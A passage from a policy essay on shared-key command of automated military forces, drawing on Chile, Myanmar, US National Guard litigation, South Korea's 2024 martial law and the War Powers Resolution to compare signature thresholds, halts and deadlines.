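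Although the council did not approve individual military orders, it chose two of the seven members of the Constitutional Court and appointed four former commanders to the Senate. The president needed its consent to declare a state of emergency or to dismiss a commander. Dismissal took five of the council's eight votes, and only four belonged to civilians, so a president had to persuade at least one commander to help remove another. Patricio Aylwin, who became president in 1990, asked Pinochet to step down as head of the army, but Pinochet refused and stayed until 1998. In 1991, the armed forces used a council meeting to reject the findings of a truth commission on killings under Pinochet's rule.

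In 2005, another reform made the council purely advisory and added the head of the lower house, giving civilians a five-to-four majority. It also abolished the appointed senators' seats. Only the president can now convene the council, and the president can dismiss commanders without its consent after informing Congress. When President Sebastián Piñera convened it during mass protests in November 2019, some civilian members questioned why, but the council could not authorize or forbid anything.

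In Myanmar, a council helped make a coup look legal. The 2008 constitution, which the army wrote, set up an 11-member National Defence and Security Council and gave the army control of six seats, although most of the seats belonged to nominally political offices. The commander in chief and his deputy held two of the six. Three more went to the ministers of defense, home affairs and border affairs, whom the commander in chief picked from among serving officers. The sixth went to a vice president nominated by the army's members of parliament. The president, the other vice president, the speakers of both houses of parliament and the foreign minister held the remaining five. Aung San Suu Kyi's civilian government avoided convening the council.

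Myanmar's constitution let the president declare a national emergency in coordination with the National Defence and Security Council and transfer all powers of government to the commander in chief. On February 1, 2021, soldiers detained President Win Myint, who later told a court that he had refused when two officers pressed him to resign on health grounds. Myint Swe, the vice president nominated by the military, became acting president, declared the emergency with the council's support, and handed power to the commander in chief, Min Aung Hlaing. The constitution normally allows two six-month extensions, but the council approved seven, and the emergency lasted until July 2025, during a civil war.

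A divided key would have helped Win Myint only if nobody could have inherited his share quickly. If the law had passed his share to the acting president at once, the soldiers could have acquired it by arresting Win Myint. A country should also classify each seat as military or civilian by who fills it. In Myanmar, the army chose generals to head two ministries with civilian-sounding names.

These cases show what officers can do when they hold half the seats or more, but not how a single chairman, chosen by an elected president, would behave among six civilians, because both armies designed their councils to protect themselves. The Chilean rule on dismissals is especially worth avoiding, because it let the commanders help decide whether they kept their jobs.

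### A share, a veto or a duty to report?

A country could give the chairman a full share that counts toward the threshold like any other. It could require the chairman to certify that each order is lawful and four of the other six holders to approve it. Or it could give the chairman no share but a duty to warn the holders in writing before they sign.

The table compares these for orders the president wants, assuming that the defense secretary always sides with the president. The Speaker, the opposition leader, the judge and the governor approve 10% of wrongful orders and 90% of needed ones. An independent chairman is equally accurate, and a loyal one supports whatever the president wants. In the last row, a warning from the chairman lowers each outsider's chance of approving a wrongful order from 10% to 5%, and a mistaken warning lowers the chance of approving a needed one from 90% to 80%.

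| Chairman's role | Wrongful orders passed, independent chairman | Wrongful orders passed, loyal chairman | Needed orders passed, independent chairman | Needed orders passed, loyal chairman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full share, 4 of 7 | 8.1% | 34% | 99.95% | 99.99% |
| Full share, 5 of 7 | 0.9% | 5.2% | 99.1% | 99.6% |
| Certificate, plus 4 of the other 6 | 0.5% | 5.2% | 89.7% | 99.6% |
| Duty to report, with 4 of the other 6 | 1.8% | 5.2% | 99.4% | 99.6% |

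With a threshold of 4, giving a share to a chairman loyal to the president is much worse than giving the chairman none, because the president gains a third signature. Raising the threshold to 5 removes that harm, because a loyal chairman's signature then only offsets the extra one required. An independent chairman does some good at that threshold.

Requiring the chairman to certify that orders are lawful stops the most wrongful orders but blocks about one needed order in ten, nearly always because the chairman is mistaken about the law. Generals are not lawyers, and the military lawyers who advise them work for the same administration that gives the orders. If a judge already has to certify that orders are lawful, a second certificate from the chairman would add more mistaken refusals than protection.

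On these figures, a full share with a threshold of 5 does slightly better against wrongful orders than a duty to report. But the figures are based on a fixed level of independence for the chairman, and a share would probably reduce it. A president would have more reason to choose a chairman for loyalty, senators would ask nominees which wars they would approve, and officers who wanted the job would have to think about their answers for years. The appointment process would bring back Huntington's subjective control. A duty to report would create less of this pressure, since the president could go ahead despite a warning if enough other holders agreed. A duty to report therefore seems the better choice for a country with a professional army under civilian control, though it depends on the other holders having the courage to act on what the chairman tells them.

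American law already allows a member of the Joint Chiefs to make recommendations to Congress after informing the defense secretary, but doesn't require it. A command law could go further and require the chairman to send every holder an opinion on any order to use force inside the country, stating what the forces would do and whether the chairman had doubts about the order's purpose. The machines should not require this opinion before acting, because the chairman could then block any such order by not writing one. It would be safer to let the holders decide whether to sign without it.

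## Can state governors hold a share, as with the National Guard?

A president can dismiss a general but not a governor, who is elected by a state's voters. Most of the time, governors also already command their states' National Guard units, which are part-time forces that each state organizes. This arrangement is the nearest American precedent for giving military authority to someone outside the federal government.

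### Three legal positions

Knight (2026), in *Joint Session Testimony*, explained to Vermont's legislature the three legal positions in which Guard members can serve. Two are named after titles of the federal code.

| Position | Who commands | Who pays | Limits on domestic policing |
|---|---|---|---|
| State active duty | Governor | State | State law |
| Title 32 | Governor | Federal government | State law |
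| Title 10 (federal service) | President | Federal government | Posse Comitatus Act |

The Posse Comitatus Act bars the military from enforcing the law unless the Constitution or Congress expressly allows it. According to The Journalist's Resource, the Act applies to Guard members only when they are in federal service. Under Title 32, the federal government can therefore pay Guard members to do police work that its own army may not do, as long as a governor agrees to command them.

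The Guard most often deploys on state active duty. Protect Democracy's *Understanding the National Guard* gives the responses to the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing and the 2025 Los Angeles wildfires as examples.

None of the three positions is a shared key. A Guard unit has one commander at a time, and federal law determines whether that is the governor or the president. Some states also have their own defense forces, which a president cannot take into federal service. A state could buy automated machines for such a force, but if only the governor could command them, the state would have the same command structure that Forethought warns about in a national army.

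### One officer, two chains of command

After a hurricane, Guard members under the governor often work beside federal troops under the president. One officer, called a dual-status commander, can lead both. Officers who enter federal service normally give up their state duties, but the statute that PolicyRisk reproduces lets them keep both roles if the president authorizes it and the governor consents. The president and governor can both give permission in advance. The officer must be a colonel or a general and take training courses, according to the DoD Inspector General.

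The president and the governor must both sign the shared commander's appointment, but neither needs the other's signature for later orders. The president's orders go to the federal troops and the governor's to the state troops. Major General Giselle Wilz, quoted by the National Guard, said the commander "works for two different principals through two different chains of command". The officer can keep the two groups from getting in each other's way, but the governor cannot block the president's orders to the federal troops. Automated forces organized this way would be two separate sets of machines, each obeying one person.

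### How far does a governor's consent bind?

The Constitution lets Congress call out the state militias to enforce federal law, suppress insurrections and repel invasions. The president commands them once they are in federal service, while the states appoint their officers and train them. Since 1933, people who join the Guard have also joined a federal reserve force, so Congress can also rely on its power to raise armies.

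For decades, a federal law required a governor's consent before Guard units could go on certain active duty missions, including training abroad. In 1985 and 1986, several governors refused or threatened to refuse consent for missions to Central America, where the Reagan administration's policy was controversial. Congress responded with the Montgomery Amendment, which bars governors from withholding consent to duty abroad over objections to its location, purpose, type or schedule. Minnesota's governor, Rudy Perpich, sued after members of his state's Guard took part in three training missions in Central America in January 1987, as the appeals court recounts in *Perpich v. United States Department of Defense*.

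The Supreme Court ruled unanimously against Perpich in 1990. It reasoned that Guard members leave the state militia while on federal duty, so the states' authority over militia training does not limit what Congress can order them to do. A governor could still object that a mission would leave the state unable to handle a local emergency. Congress had taken away the governors' veto once several of them tried to use it against a president's foreign policy, and it could take away a governor's share just as quickly if that share rested on an ordinary law.

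Other laws let a president take Guard units into federal service without the governor's consent. Section 12406 of Title 10 allows this in case of invasion or rebellion, or when the president is "unable with the regular forces to execute the laws". The Insurrection Act gives the president broader power to use the Guard and the regular army, in some cases against a state's wishes.

There are good reasons to let the president take control of a state's Guard without the governor's consent. In 1957, Governor Orval Faubus of Arkansas used his Guard to keep nine Black students out of a high school in Little Rock, in defiance of a federal court's desegregation order. President Eisenhower took the Arkansas Guard into federal service and sent Army paratroopers to protect the students. If Faubus had been able to veto the takeover, he could have kept the students out for longer.

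### Los Angeles, Portland and Chicago

On June 7, 2025, after protesters in Los Angeles clashed with immigration officers, Trump called 2,000 members of the California Guard into federal service under Section 12406. His defense secretary called up another 2,000 two days later. No president had ever used that law without the governor's consent, according to CalMatters (2025).

The law requires orders to go "through the governors". The defense secretary sent the order to California's adjutant general, who runs the state's Guard, with "Through: The Governor of California" in the title. The adjutant general handed over command and forwarded the papers to Governor Gavin Newsom, who sued. On June 12, a district judge ordered the troops returned, but the appeals court paused that ruling.

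The Ninth Circuit explained why a week later in *Newsom v. Trump* (2025). The court rejected the government's claim that judges could not review the president's decision, but said they must be highly deferential and ask only whether it reflected a "colorable assessment" of the facts and law. Evidence of thrown concrete and a battered garage gate was enough to meet that test. The judges also held that the adjutant general could issue the order in Newsom's name, and that the governor had no right to refuse it or be consulted. A cryptographic share would at least stop a subordinate from consenting for the governor, provided the governor alone controlled the share.

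In October 2025, Trump called up 300 members of the Illinois Guard to protect federal personnel and property around Chicago. In *Trump v. Illinois* (2025), the Supreme Court left in place an order blocking him. The majority concluded that "regular forces" in Section 12406 probably means the military, not civilian officers. On that reading, a president who calls up the Guard to enforce the law must be unable to enforce it even with the regular military, and must have legal authority to use the military for that purpose. The government had not identified any such authority.

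Justice Brett Kavanaugh agreed with the result but not with all the reasoning. He worried that the ruling would keep the president from using the Guard even if a mob were about to storm a courthouse in Philadelphia and the Army could not get there in time. He also pointed out that presidents might respond by sending regular troops more often. Trump had already sent about 700 Marines to Los Angeles alongside the Guard. Any rule that requires a governor's consent should therefore cover all automated forces, or a president could use the ones it left out.

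The Court ruled on December 23. On December 31, Trump announced he would withdraw the Guard from Los Angeles, Portland and Chicago, and an appeals court returned the California Guard to Newsom, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump must relinquish California National Guard to Newsom, appeals court rules*. The government later dropped its appeals in the Portland case, and the Ninth Circuit dismissed them in February 2026 in an order written by Murguia (2026).

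A final ruling on the first Los Angeles call-up came 16 months after it began, when the troops were long gone. On October 23, 2026, a divided Ninth Circuit panel held that the call-up was probably illegal after all. Somin (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump Illegally Federalized National Guard in Los Angeles*, reports that the court gave the president only limited deference and defined "rebellion" narrowly. Governors won most of these cases, but the federal government kept at least some of California's troops for nearly seven months while the courts decided. If the machines had required a governor's signature, the president would have had to go to court, and the troops would have stayed in their barracks.

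### Troops from a willing state

When a judge stopped Trump from using Oregon's own Guard in Portland, the administration sent some of the California troops it already controlled, as JURIST's *Federal judge orders Trump to end California National Guard federalization* describes. Neither state's governor wanted them there. The administration also called up members of the Texas Guard, one day after calling up the Illinois Guard, and sent them to Chicago. Texas's Republican governor, Greg Abbott, said he had fully authorized the call-up, but Illinois's Democratic governor, JB Pritzker, opposed it.

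Washington, D.C., is not a state, and the president commands its Guard. By December 2025, nine states, all with Republican governors, had also sent troops there. These troops were under Title 32, so their governors formally commanded them, but the city argued that the administration actually controlled them, according to States United's *District of Columbia v. Trump*. A district judge ruled against the deployment in November, and an appeals court let it continue in December, but said that sending one state's Guard into another without the consent of the receiving state's governor would be "constitutionally troubling" (New Hampshire Public Radio (2025)). The appeals court heard arguments in October 2026 and questioned the government about the deployment's legality, AP (2026) reported.

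A governor can refuse a president of the same party, as Vermont's Republican governor, Phil Scott, did when he declined to send troops to Washington. But a president who can choose among governors needs only one to agree. If the machines accepted a signature from any of the 50, and each governor independently had a 10% chance of approving a wrongful order, the chance that at least one would sign is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5%. The rule must therefore specify which governor has to sign. For an operation in Chicago, that should be the governor of Illinois, wherever the machines come from.

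Even the governor of the affected state may not represent the wishes of the city where forces are deployed. Tennessee's governor, Bill Lee, agreed to a Guard deployment in Memphis in 2025, and local officials sued to stop it. In November, a state judge ruled that Lee had probably exceeded his authority under Tennessee law, but let the deployment continue during an appeal.

### One governor, a panel or the affected state?

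A president cannot dismiss governors but can put pressure on them. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Control of the National Guard Not in Federal Service* explains that a state that breaks federal rules for the Guard can lose federal Guard funding. A president might also threaten to withhold disaster aid. Governors have less to contribute to decisions about foreign operations. They have no intelligence agencies abroad, and a governor of Wyoming would be deciding about a war on behalf of fewer than 600,000 people.

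The simplest design gives one share to a governor and rotates it to a different state each year. In 2025, Republicans held 27 of the 50 governorships, so a randomly chosen governor had a 54% chance of belonging to the president's party. A plotter who knew the schedule could also wait for a loyal governor's turn.

A panel would reduce that risk. Congress has provided for a Council of Governors, which advises the federal government on the Guard and homeland defense. It has ten members, no more than five from one party. Suppose such a panel held one share and needed seven votes to use it. If the five governors from the president's party always agreed with the president and the other five decided independently, with the usual probabilities, the panel would approve 8% of wrongful orders and 99.95% of needed ones. If it needed only six votes, it would approve 41% of wrongful orders. The president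 chooses the existing council's members, so for a command key, each party's governors should elect their own members instead. Reaching seven governors would also take longer than reaching one.

The third design requires the consent of the state where the machines would operate, and gives governors no part in foreign operations. The table compares this design with one in which a governor's share counts toward the threshold like any other. It covers domestic orders the president wants, and assumes that the defense secretary, the chairman and the Speaker always side with the president. It also assumes that the judge, the opposition leader and an independent governor each approve 10% of wrongful orders and 90% of needed ones.

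| Governor's part | Wrongful orders passed, independent governor | Wrongful orders passed, loyal governor | Needed orders passed, independent governor | Needed orders passed, loyal governor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, 5 of the other 6 | 19% | 19% | 99% | 99% |
| Ordinary share, 5 of 7 | 27% | 100% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Consent required, plus 5 of the other 6 | 1.9% | 19% | 89% | 99% |
| Ordinary share, 6 of 7 | 2.8% | 19% | 97% | 99% |

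If an order needs five signatures, adding a governor to the council makes wrongful orders easier to pass, even if the governor is independent, because the president has one more person to ask. Requiring the governor's consent never makes them easier to pass, though it adds no protection if the governor is loyal to the president. But an independent governor whose consent is required will mistakenly block about one needed order in ten. The rule in the last row avoids most of those mistakes by letting the other six holders overrule the governor if they all agree.

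An exception for unanimity among the other six might not have helped in Little Rock, because the Speaker or the leader of the opposition in the Senate could have refused. In 1957, both were Democrats from Texas, and their party's southern wing defended segregation. A narrower exception would let a federal judge replace the governor's consent after finding that state officials were obstructing a court order, a condition Eisenhower could easily have met.

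A consent rule for domestic operations also has some support in the Constitution, which requires the United States to protect a state against "domestic violence" when the state asks for help. One judge, in a statement published by the Ninth Circuit (2025) in the Oregon case, traced that clause's close connection to the militia clauses and urged colleagues to reconsider how much they defer to presidents who send the Guard into a state that objects. Under the clause, the request must come from the state's legislature, or from its governor only if the legislature cannot meet. But other parts of the Constitution let the federal government enforce its own laws without an invitation, and the Insurrection Act relies on them. To require consent, Congress would have to amend that act as well, and a president might argue that no law can make the protection of federal buildings depend on a governor's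 approval.

To enforce the rule, the machines could store a public key for each state and operate in a state only with its governor's signature. An operation that crossed a state line would need signatures from both governors. A coup, however, would probably begin in Washington, which has no governor. Congress could let the city's elected mayor sign instead, but it has far more power over the city than over a state and could revoke the mayor's share by law. A safer rule for the capital might require signatures from the mayor and at least one of the governors of neighboring Maryland and Virginia.

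## Should starting, continuing and stopping an operation need different keys?

The consent rule for governors would apply only to operations inside a state, so it already treats one kind of order differently. A country could go further and set separate thresholds for starting, continuing and stopping an operation. The number of signatures each should need depends on whether wrongly allowing it or wrongly blocking it does more harm, and on what the machines do if the keyholders do nothing.

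| Act | Usually the worse mistake | If nobody signs | Signatures needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack abroad | Approving a wrongful order | The machines stay put | Many |
| Defense against an attack in progress | Blocking a needed order | They follow a standing order, if there is one | Few |
| Use at home | Approving a wrongful order | They stay in their barracks | Most of all |
| Continuation past a deadline | Depends on the operation | They stop | As many as for starting |
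| Halt | Failing to stop a wrongful operation | They carry on | Few |

An attack abroad can often wait a day, but not when an ally is already being invaded. Sending machines into the country's own cities calls for even more caution, because a coup may be permanent and police can usually contain a riot for a few hours.

A low threshold for defense lets a council act even after an enemy has killed or cut off several keyholders, but it also makes an attack easier to present as defense. Orders approved under the low threshold should therefore keep the machines out of cities and on their own side of the border, even though the council would then need more signatures to follow an invader into a city.

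When an operation reaches a deadline, the key holders know more than they did when they signed. But they have also staked their reputations on the operation, and an enemy who knows the date can try to hold out until then.

### How many holders should be able to stop an operation?

If stopping also took five signatures, a president with three loyal holders could keep any operation going, because only three people would be left to sign for a halt. But the fewer signatures a halt requires, the more easily a few mistaken holders can end a needed operation.

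If each of the seven holders has a 0.1 probability of trying to stop a needed operation, independently of the others, the chance that none of them tries is 0.9⁷, or 47.8%. The chance that exactly one tries is 7 × 0.1 × 0.9⁶, or 37.2%, and the chance that two or more try is 15%. The table also uses a 0.9 probability that an independent holder tries to stop a wrongful operation, and a probability of zero for loyal holders.

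| Signatures needed to halt | Needed operations stopped, all independent | Wrongful operations stopped, all independent | Wrongful operations stopped, president and three loyal holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | Nearly 100% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 15% | 99.999% | 97.2% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 99.98% | 72.9% |
| 4 | 0.27% | 99.7% | 0 |

Letting any two holders stop an operation also makes it harder to start one. If an order needs five of seven signatures and gets exactly five, the two holders who refused can stop it a minute later, so it effectively needs six. If a halt takes three holders, at least one who signed the order has to join in. A three-person halt seems about right for an attack abroad, since a signer misled by a false briefing could still help undo the mistake. At home, the extra protection of a two-person halt may justify losing some needed operations.

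Long operations give key holders more chances to be wrong. If they judged a needed operation afresh every week, a rule letting any three stop it would end it within ten weeks 23% of the time, and a rule letting any two stop it would end it 80% of the time. Real holders would mostly repeat their earlier judgment, so the true figures would be lower.

One remedy is to let any two holders stop the machines for a day, after which the operation would resume unless a third agreed to the halt. In the example with independent holders, 15% of needed operations would pause, but 12.4% would resume the next day and only 2.6% would stay stopped. Alternatively, the machines could stay stopped until five holders signed again. This gives the same result if everybody can be reached and nobody changes their mind, because when only two holders want the halt, the other five are just enough to restart the operation.

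The two rules give different results when a keyholder is missing. Suppose three holders are loyal to the president, two of the other three call a halt, and the president's allies detain the third. A halt that expires unless confirmed will lapse, because nobody can confirm it. If a restart takes five signatures, the machines stay stopped, because the president has only four. An expiring halt is therefore better suited to wars abroad than to deployments at home.

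Engineers face a similar problem when a weapon recovers from jamming. Burak Oktenli, writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, describes a weapon that correctly restricts its own permissions after losing its data link. If it regains them all at the first clear signal, an enemy can influence when it fires by jamming it in pulses. Oktenli's rule is "Contract immediately, but recover deliberately." The weapon should need sustained evidence, independent confirmation or fresh human input before it regains a permission. Restarting an operation after a halt should likewise require a new order.

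An enemy could respond by jamming constantly. Oktenli answers that a weapon can lose permission to attack but still navigate, observe or return to base. Halted machines should also be able to shoot down incoming missiles. The resolution on Iran that the Senate rejected in November 2026 made a similar exception for forces needed to defend the United States, according to Project Euthyna. Machines guarding the legislature need an exception too, or two conspirators on the council could halt them just before armed men arrived.

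### Six hours in Seoul

In December 2024, South Korea's legislature stopped a military operation that the president had started against it. Under the constitution, the president may declare martial law after the Cabinet has discussed it, but must lift it if a majority of all members of the National Assembly demand this.

1. Shortly before the declaration, President Yoon Suk Yeol called 11 Cabinet members to his office. Several later testified that he told them of his decision and did not ask for their views, as Kim (2026), in *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*, reports.
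2. At about 10:30 p.m. on December 3, Yoon declared martial law on television. A military decree banned political activity, including the Assembly's, from 11 p.m.
3. Police blocked the Assembly's gates, and special forces began landing by helicopter shortly before midnight. Some soldiers broke windows to get into the main building.
4. Lawmakers climbed fences or slipped past the cordon. At about 1 a.m., 190 of the 300 members voted, all of them to end martial law. Eighteen belonged to Yoon's own party.
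5. The troops withdrew, and at about 4:30 a.m. the Cabinet lifted the decree.

The Assembly needed 151 votes, so the motion would have failed if the cordon had kept out 40 of the lawmakers who voted. The commander of the special forces testified that Yoon telephoned and told him to break down the doors and drag people out, because too few members seemed to have arrived for a vote. Yoon denied this and said he had meant martial law as a warning. The soldiers never entered the chamber. A colonel from another unit testified that his superior had told him to bring lawmakers out, and that he himself had ordered reinforcements to stop before a bridge on the way to the Assembly.

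When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it found that the decree lacked legal grounds and that he had not followed the required procedures. The court said the Assembly was able to vote quickly because citizens resisted and soldiers and police carried out their orders half-heartedly.

In July 2026, the Supreme Court upheld a seven-year sentence against Yoon, partly for violating Cabinet members' right to deliberate. He had called nine other members to the meeting too late or not at all. The courts also found that he later falsified the official proclamation to hide this lapse, then destroyed it. He has appealed a separate life sentence for rebellion.

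The judges have had more trouble deciding what the ministers were doing there. In November 2026, the Supreme Court voted nine to three to overturn former prime minister Han Duck-soo's conviction for helping Yoon by assembling a Cabinet meeting. KSL's *South Korea's top court overturns charges against ex-prime minister* reports that the majority thought prosecutors had not proved that Han meant to help. Han had testified that he tried to talk Yoon out of it. A week later, the court confirmed Yoon's acquittal on a charge of lying about whether he had planned a Cabinet meeting before Han proposed one. Prosecutors believed Yoon first called six members and then summoned more to reach a quorum, according to Yonhap's *Supreme Court confirms ex-President Yoon's acquittal in perjury case* (2026).

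If the forces had needed the ministers' cryptographic signatures to act, Yoon could not have gone ahead after only informing the ministers, and a proclamation written afterward would not have helped him. Judges would still have had to work out why each minister signed.

### What if the soldiers had been machines?

Machines ordered to let nobody through would not have carried out the order half-heartedly, and keeping out just 40 more lawmakers would have left the Assembly short of the 151 votes it needed. If the machines had obeyed Yoon alone, the vote would probably have failed. Even if it had passed, it would have stopped the machines only if they could receive the Assembly's decision and treated it as binding.

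A legislature could make itself harder to blockade by letting members sign from wherever they are. If the Assembly divided a halting share among its 300 members so that any 151 could use it, soldiers could not prevent a halt by surrounding one building. But plotters could shut down the telephone network instead, and the machines would keep operating if no halt order reached them.

It is safer for an operation to end, rather than continue, when nobody acts. Suppose a deployment in the capital ended after six hours unless 151 members of the Assembly signed to continue it. A president who blockaded the Assembly would then block the signatures needed to keep the troops deployed. The rule would have to require a majority of all members, not just those present, or the president could let in only supporters. But troops can arrest a lot of people in six hours, and if a real attack scattered the legislature,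 its members might be unable to renew a deployment that the country needed.

### A deadline that presidents interpret

The War Powers Resolution has set a deadline of this kind for US operations abroad since 1973. A president who sends forces into hostilities must report it to Congress within 48 hours, and the report starts a 60-day deadline for withdrawing them unless Congress authorizes the operation. Congress does not have to act to end an unauthorized operation, which matters more since *Chadha* made its orders to withdraw subject to a presidential veto.

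The clock applies only to "hostilities", which the law does not define. The House committee that worked on it wanted the word to cover even a tense confrontation in which nobody had fired. Since 1975, administrations have usually limited it to exchanges of fire with enemy units. Just Security's *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution* recounts how presidents of both parties have used this room for interpretation:

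| Operation | The administration's approach |
|---|---|
| Clashes with Iran in the Persian Gulf, 1987–88 | Treated each clash as a separate event for at least ten months |
| Libya, 2011 | Argued that limited air strikes without ground troops were not hostilities |
| Islamic State, 2014 | Reported strikes separately, then relied on a 2001 authorization |
| Militias in Iraq and Syria, 2023–24 | Reported each set of strikes separately |
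| Alleged drug boats, 2025 | Argued that strikes mostly by unmanned aircraft put no Americans in danger |
| Iran, 2026 | Argued that a ceasefire had ended the hostilities |

The deadline for the war with Iran was May 1, 2026. That day, Trump wrote to Congress that hostilities had "terminated" and that the two sides had not exchanged fire since April 7. He also wrote in the letter that the threat from Iran remained significant, PBS News reported. The Navy was still blockading Iranian ports. A US destroyer had fired on and disabled an Iranian ship on April 19, and US forces destroyed six Iranian speedboats on May 4. The next day, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs said that Iran had attacked US forces more than ten times since the ceasefire.

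When both houses voted in June to direct a withdrawal, a White House official repeated that there were no hostilities left to withdraw from, Zengerle reported. It was unclear who could sue to enforce the law. Gregory Meeks, a senior House Democrat, said in July that he would propose that the House sue (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In September, the advocacy group NIAC Action asked a court to declare the war unconstitutional (Hurowitz, 2026, *Congress Failed Again to Stop Trump's Iran War*). The administration was still pursuing the war in late November. *Congress's Options for Ending the Iran War* (Anderson, 2026) concluded that even the incoming Democratic majorities would be far short of the votes needed to override a veto.

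The clock still has some value because it forces presidents to explain themselves and legislators to take a position. It is also not obviously unconstitutional, since the Justice Department accepted in 1980 that Congress could set a 60-day limit. But the president decides when the clock is running, and no one else can readily stop the forces.

The argument about drug boats is the most worrying when applied to automated forces. If an operation counts as hostilities only when it endangers a country's own soldiers, an army without soldiers could fight for years before the time limit began to run.

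A machine's clock would not depend on that definition. The machines could reject orders to attack targets in a foreign country more than 60 days after the first attack there, unless the orders had the legislature's signature. All operations in the same country would have to share one clock. Otherwise a president could submit a new order every 59 days and call it a new operation, as administrations have done with their reports.

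A deadline that worked would give more power to a minority. In the US Senate, 41 members can usually block a bill by filibuster. With such a deadline, they could have ended the war with Iran on May 1 by refusing to renew it, even though 53 senators had voted in March against ending it. Congress could exempt renewals from the filibuster, as it already does for some budget bills, so that a simple majority would be enough.

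### Signing before anyone knows the targets

No council could approve each strike in a campaign like the one in Iran, and operations on computer networks leave even less time to decide. Deeks describes a Pentagon system that inspected three million packets of data a second for signs of an attack. The National Security Agency reportedly wanted one that would also strike back by itself. A council could safely approve a system that only inspects traffic in advance, but one that strikes back could start a conflict with another country before any key holder knew about it. A standing order for defense should therefore let machines block an attack but require new signatures before they retaliate abroad.

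For planned operations, the key holders would approve a mission and its limits. If an autonomous weapon cannot finish an engagement within its limits, Pentagon policy already requires it to stop the engagement or get instructions from its operator.

The danger is that key holders approve too much in advance, as Congress has done. *Delegating War Powers* (2024) observes that in every major US war of the previous sixty years, Congress had authorized force but let the president decide whether to start the war. The 2026 war with Iran broke this pattern. After the September 11 attacks, Congress authorized force against those responsible and anyone who had harbored them. In 2014, the Obama administration used that authorization against the Islamic State, which al-Qaeda had disowned that year. The Trump administration was still citing it for some strikes in 2026. Few of the legislators who voted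 in 2001 are likely to have expected either use.

A broad order could do the same to a command key. Suppose the president and three loyal holders need a fifth signature, and the other three holders decide independently with the usual probabilities. If the president has to submit a wrongful mission separately, it passes 27% of the time. But the president could wait for a real emergency and ask for an order that lets the machines do whatever is necessary for the next year. If the other three holders judge that order by the emergency, it passes 99.9% of the time. The president alone can then decide to use it for the wrongful mission months later, even though the threshold is still five signatures.

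Presidents also delegate their powers. *(Sub)Delegating National Security Powers* (2024) gives the example of President Eisenhower, who authorized seven military officials to launch nuclear weapons. Delegation can be sensible when an attack might cut off the president, but it makes it harder to know whom to blame, and the recipients may not use the power as the president intended. When they rank below the defense secretary, control also moves from civilians to the military. The article predicts that the speed of modern war will create pressure to delegate more, including to AI systems.

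The same could happen if a council let a general choose when and where to attack. The holders would then decide little more than which general was in charge. To prevent this, the rule could let anyone in the chain of command narrow an order but require the original number of signatures to widen it.

According to *(Sub)Delegating National Security Powers*, Congress and even presidents do not know of all the delegations in force. Every key holder on a command council should therefore have a current list of standing orders, with the limits and expiry date of each. Machines could help keep the list complete by rejecting any order not on it.
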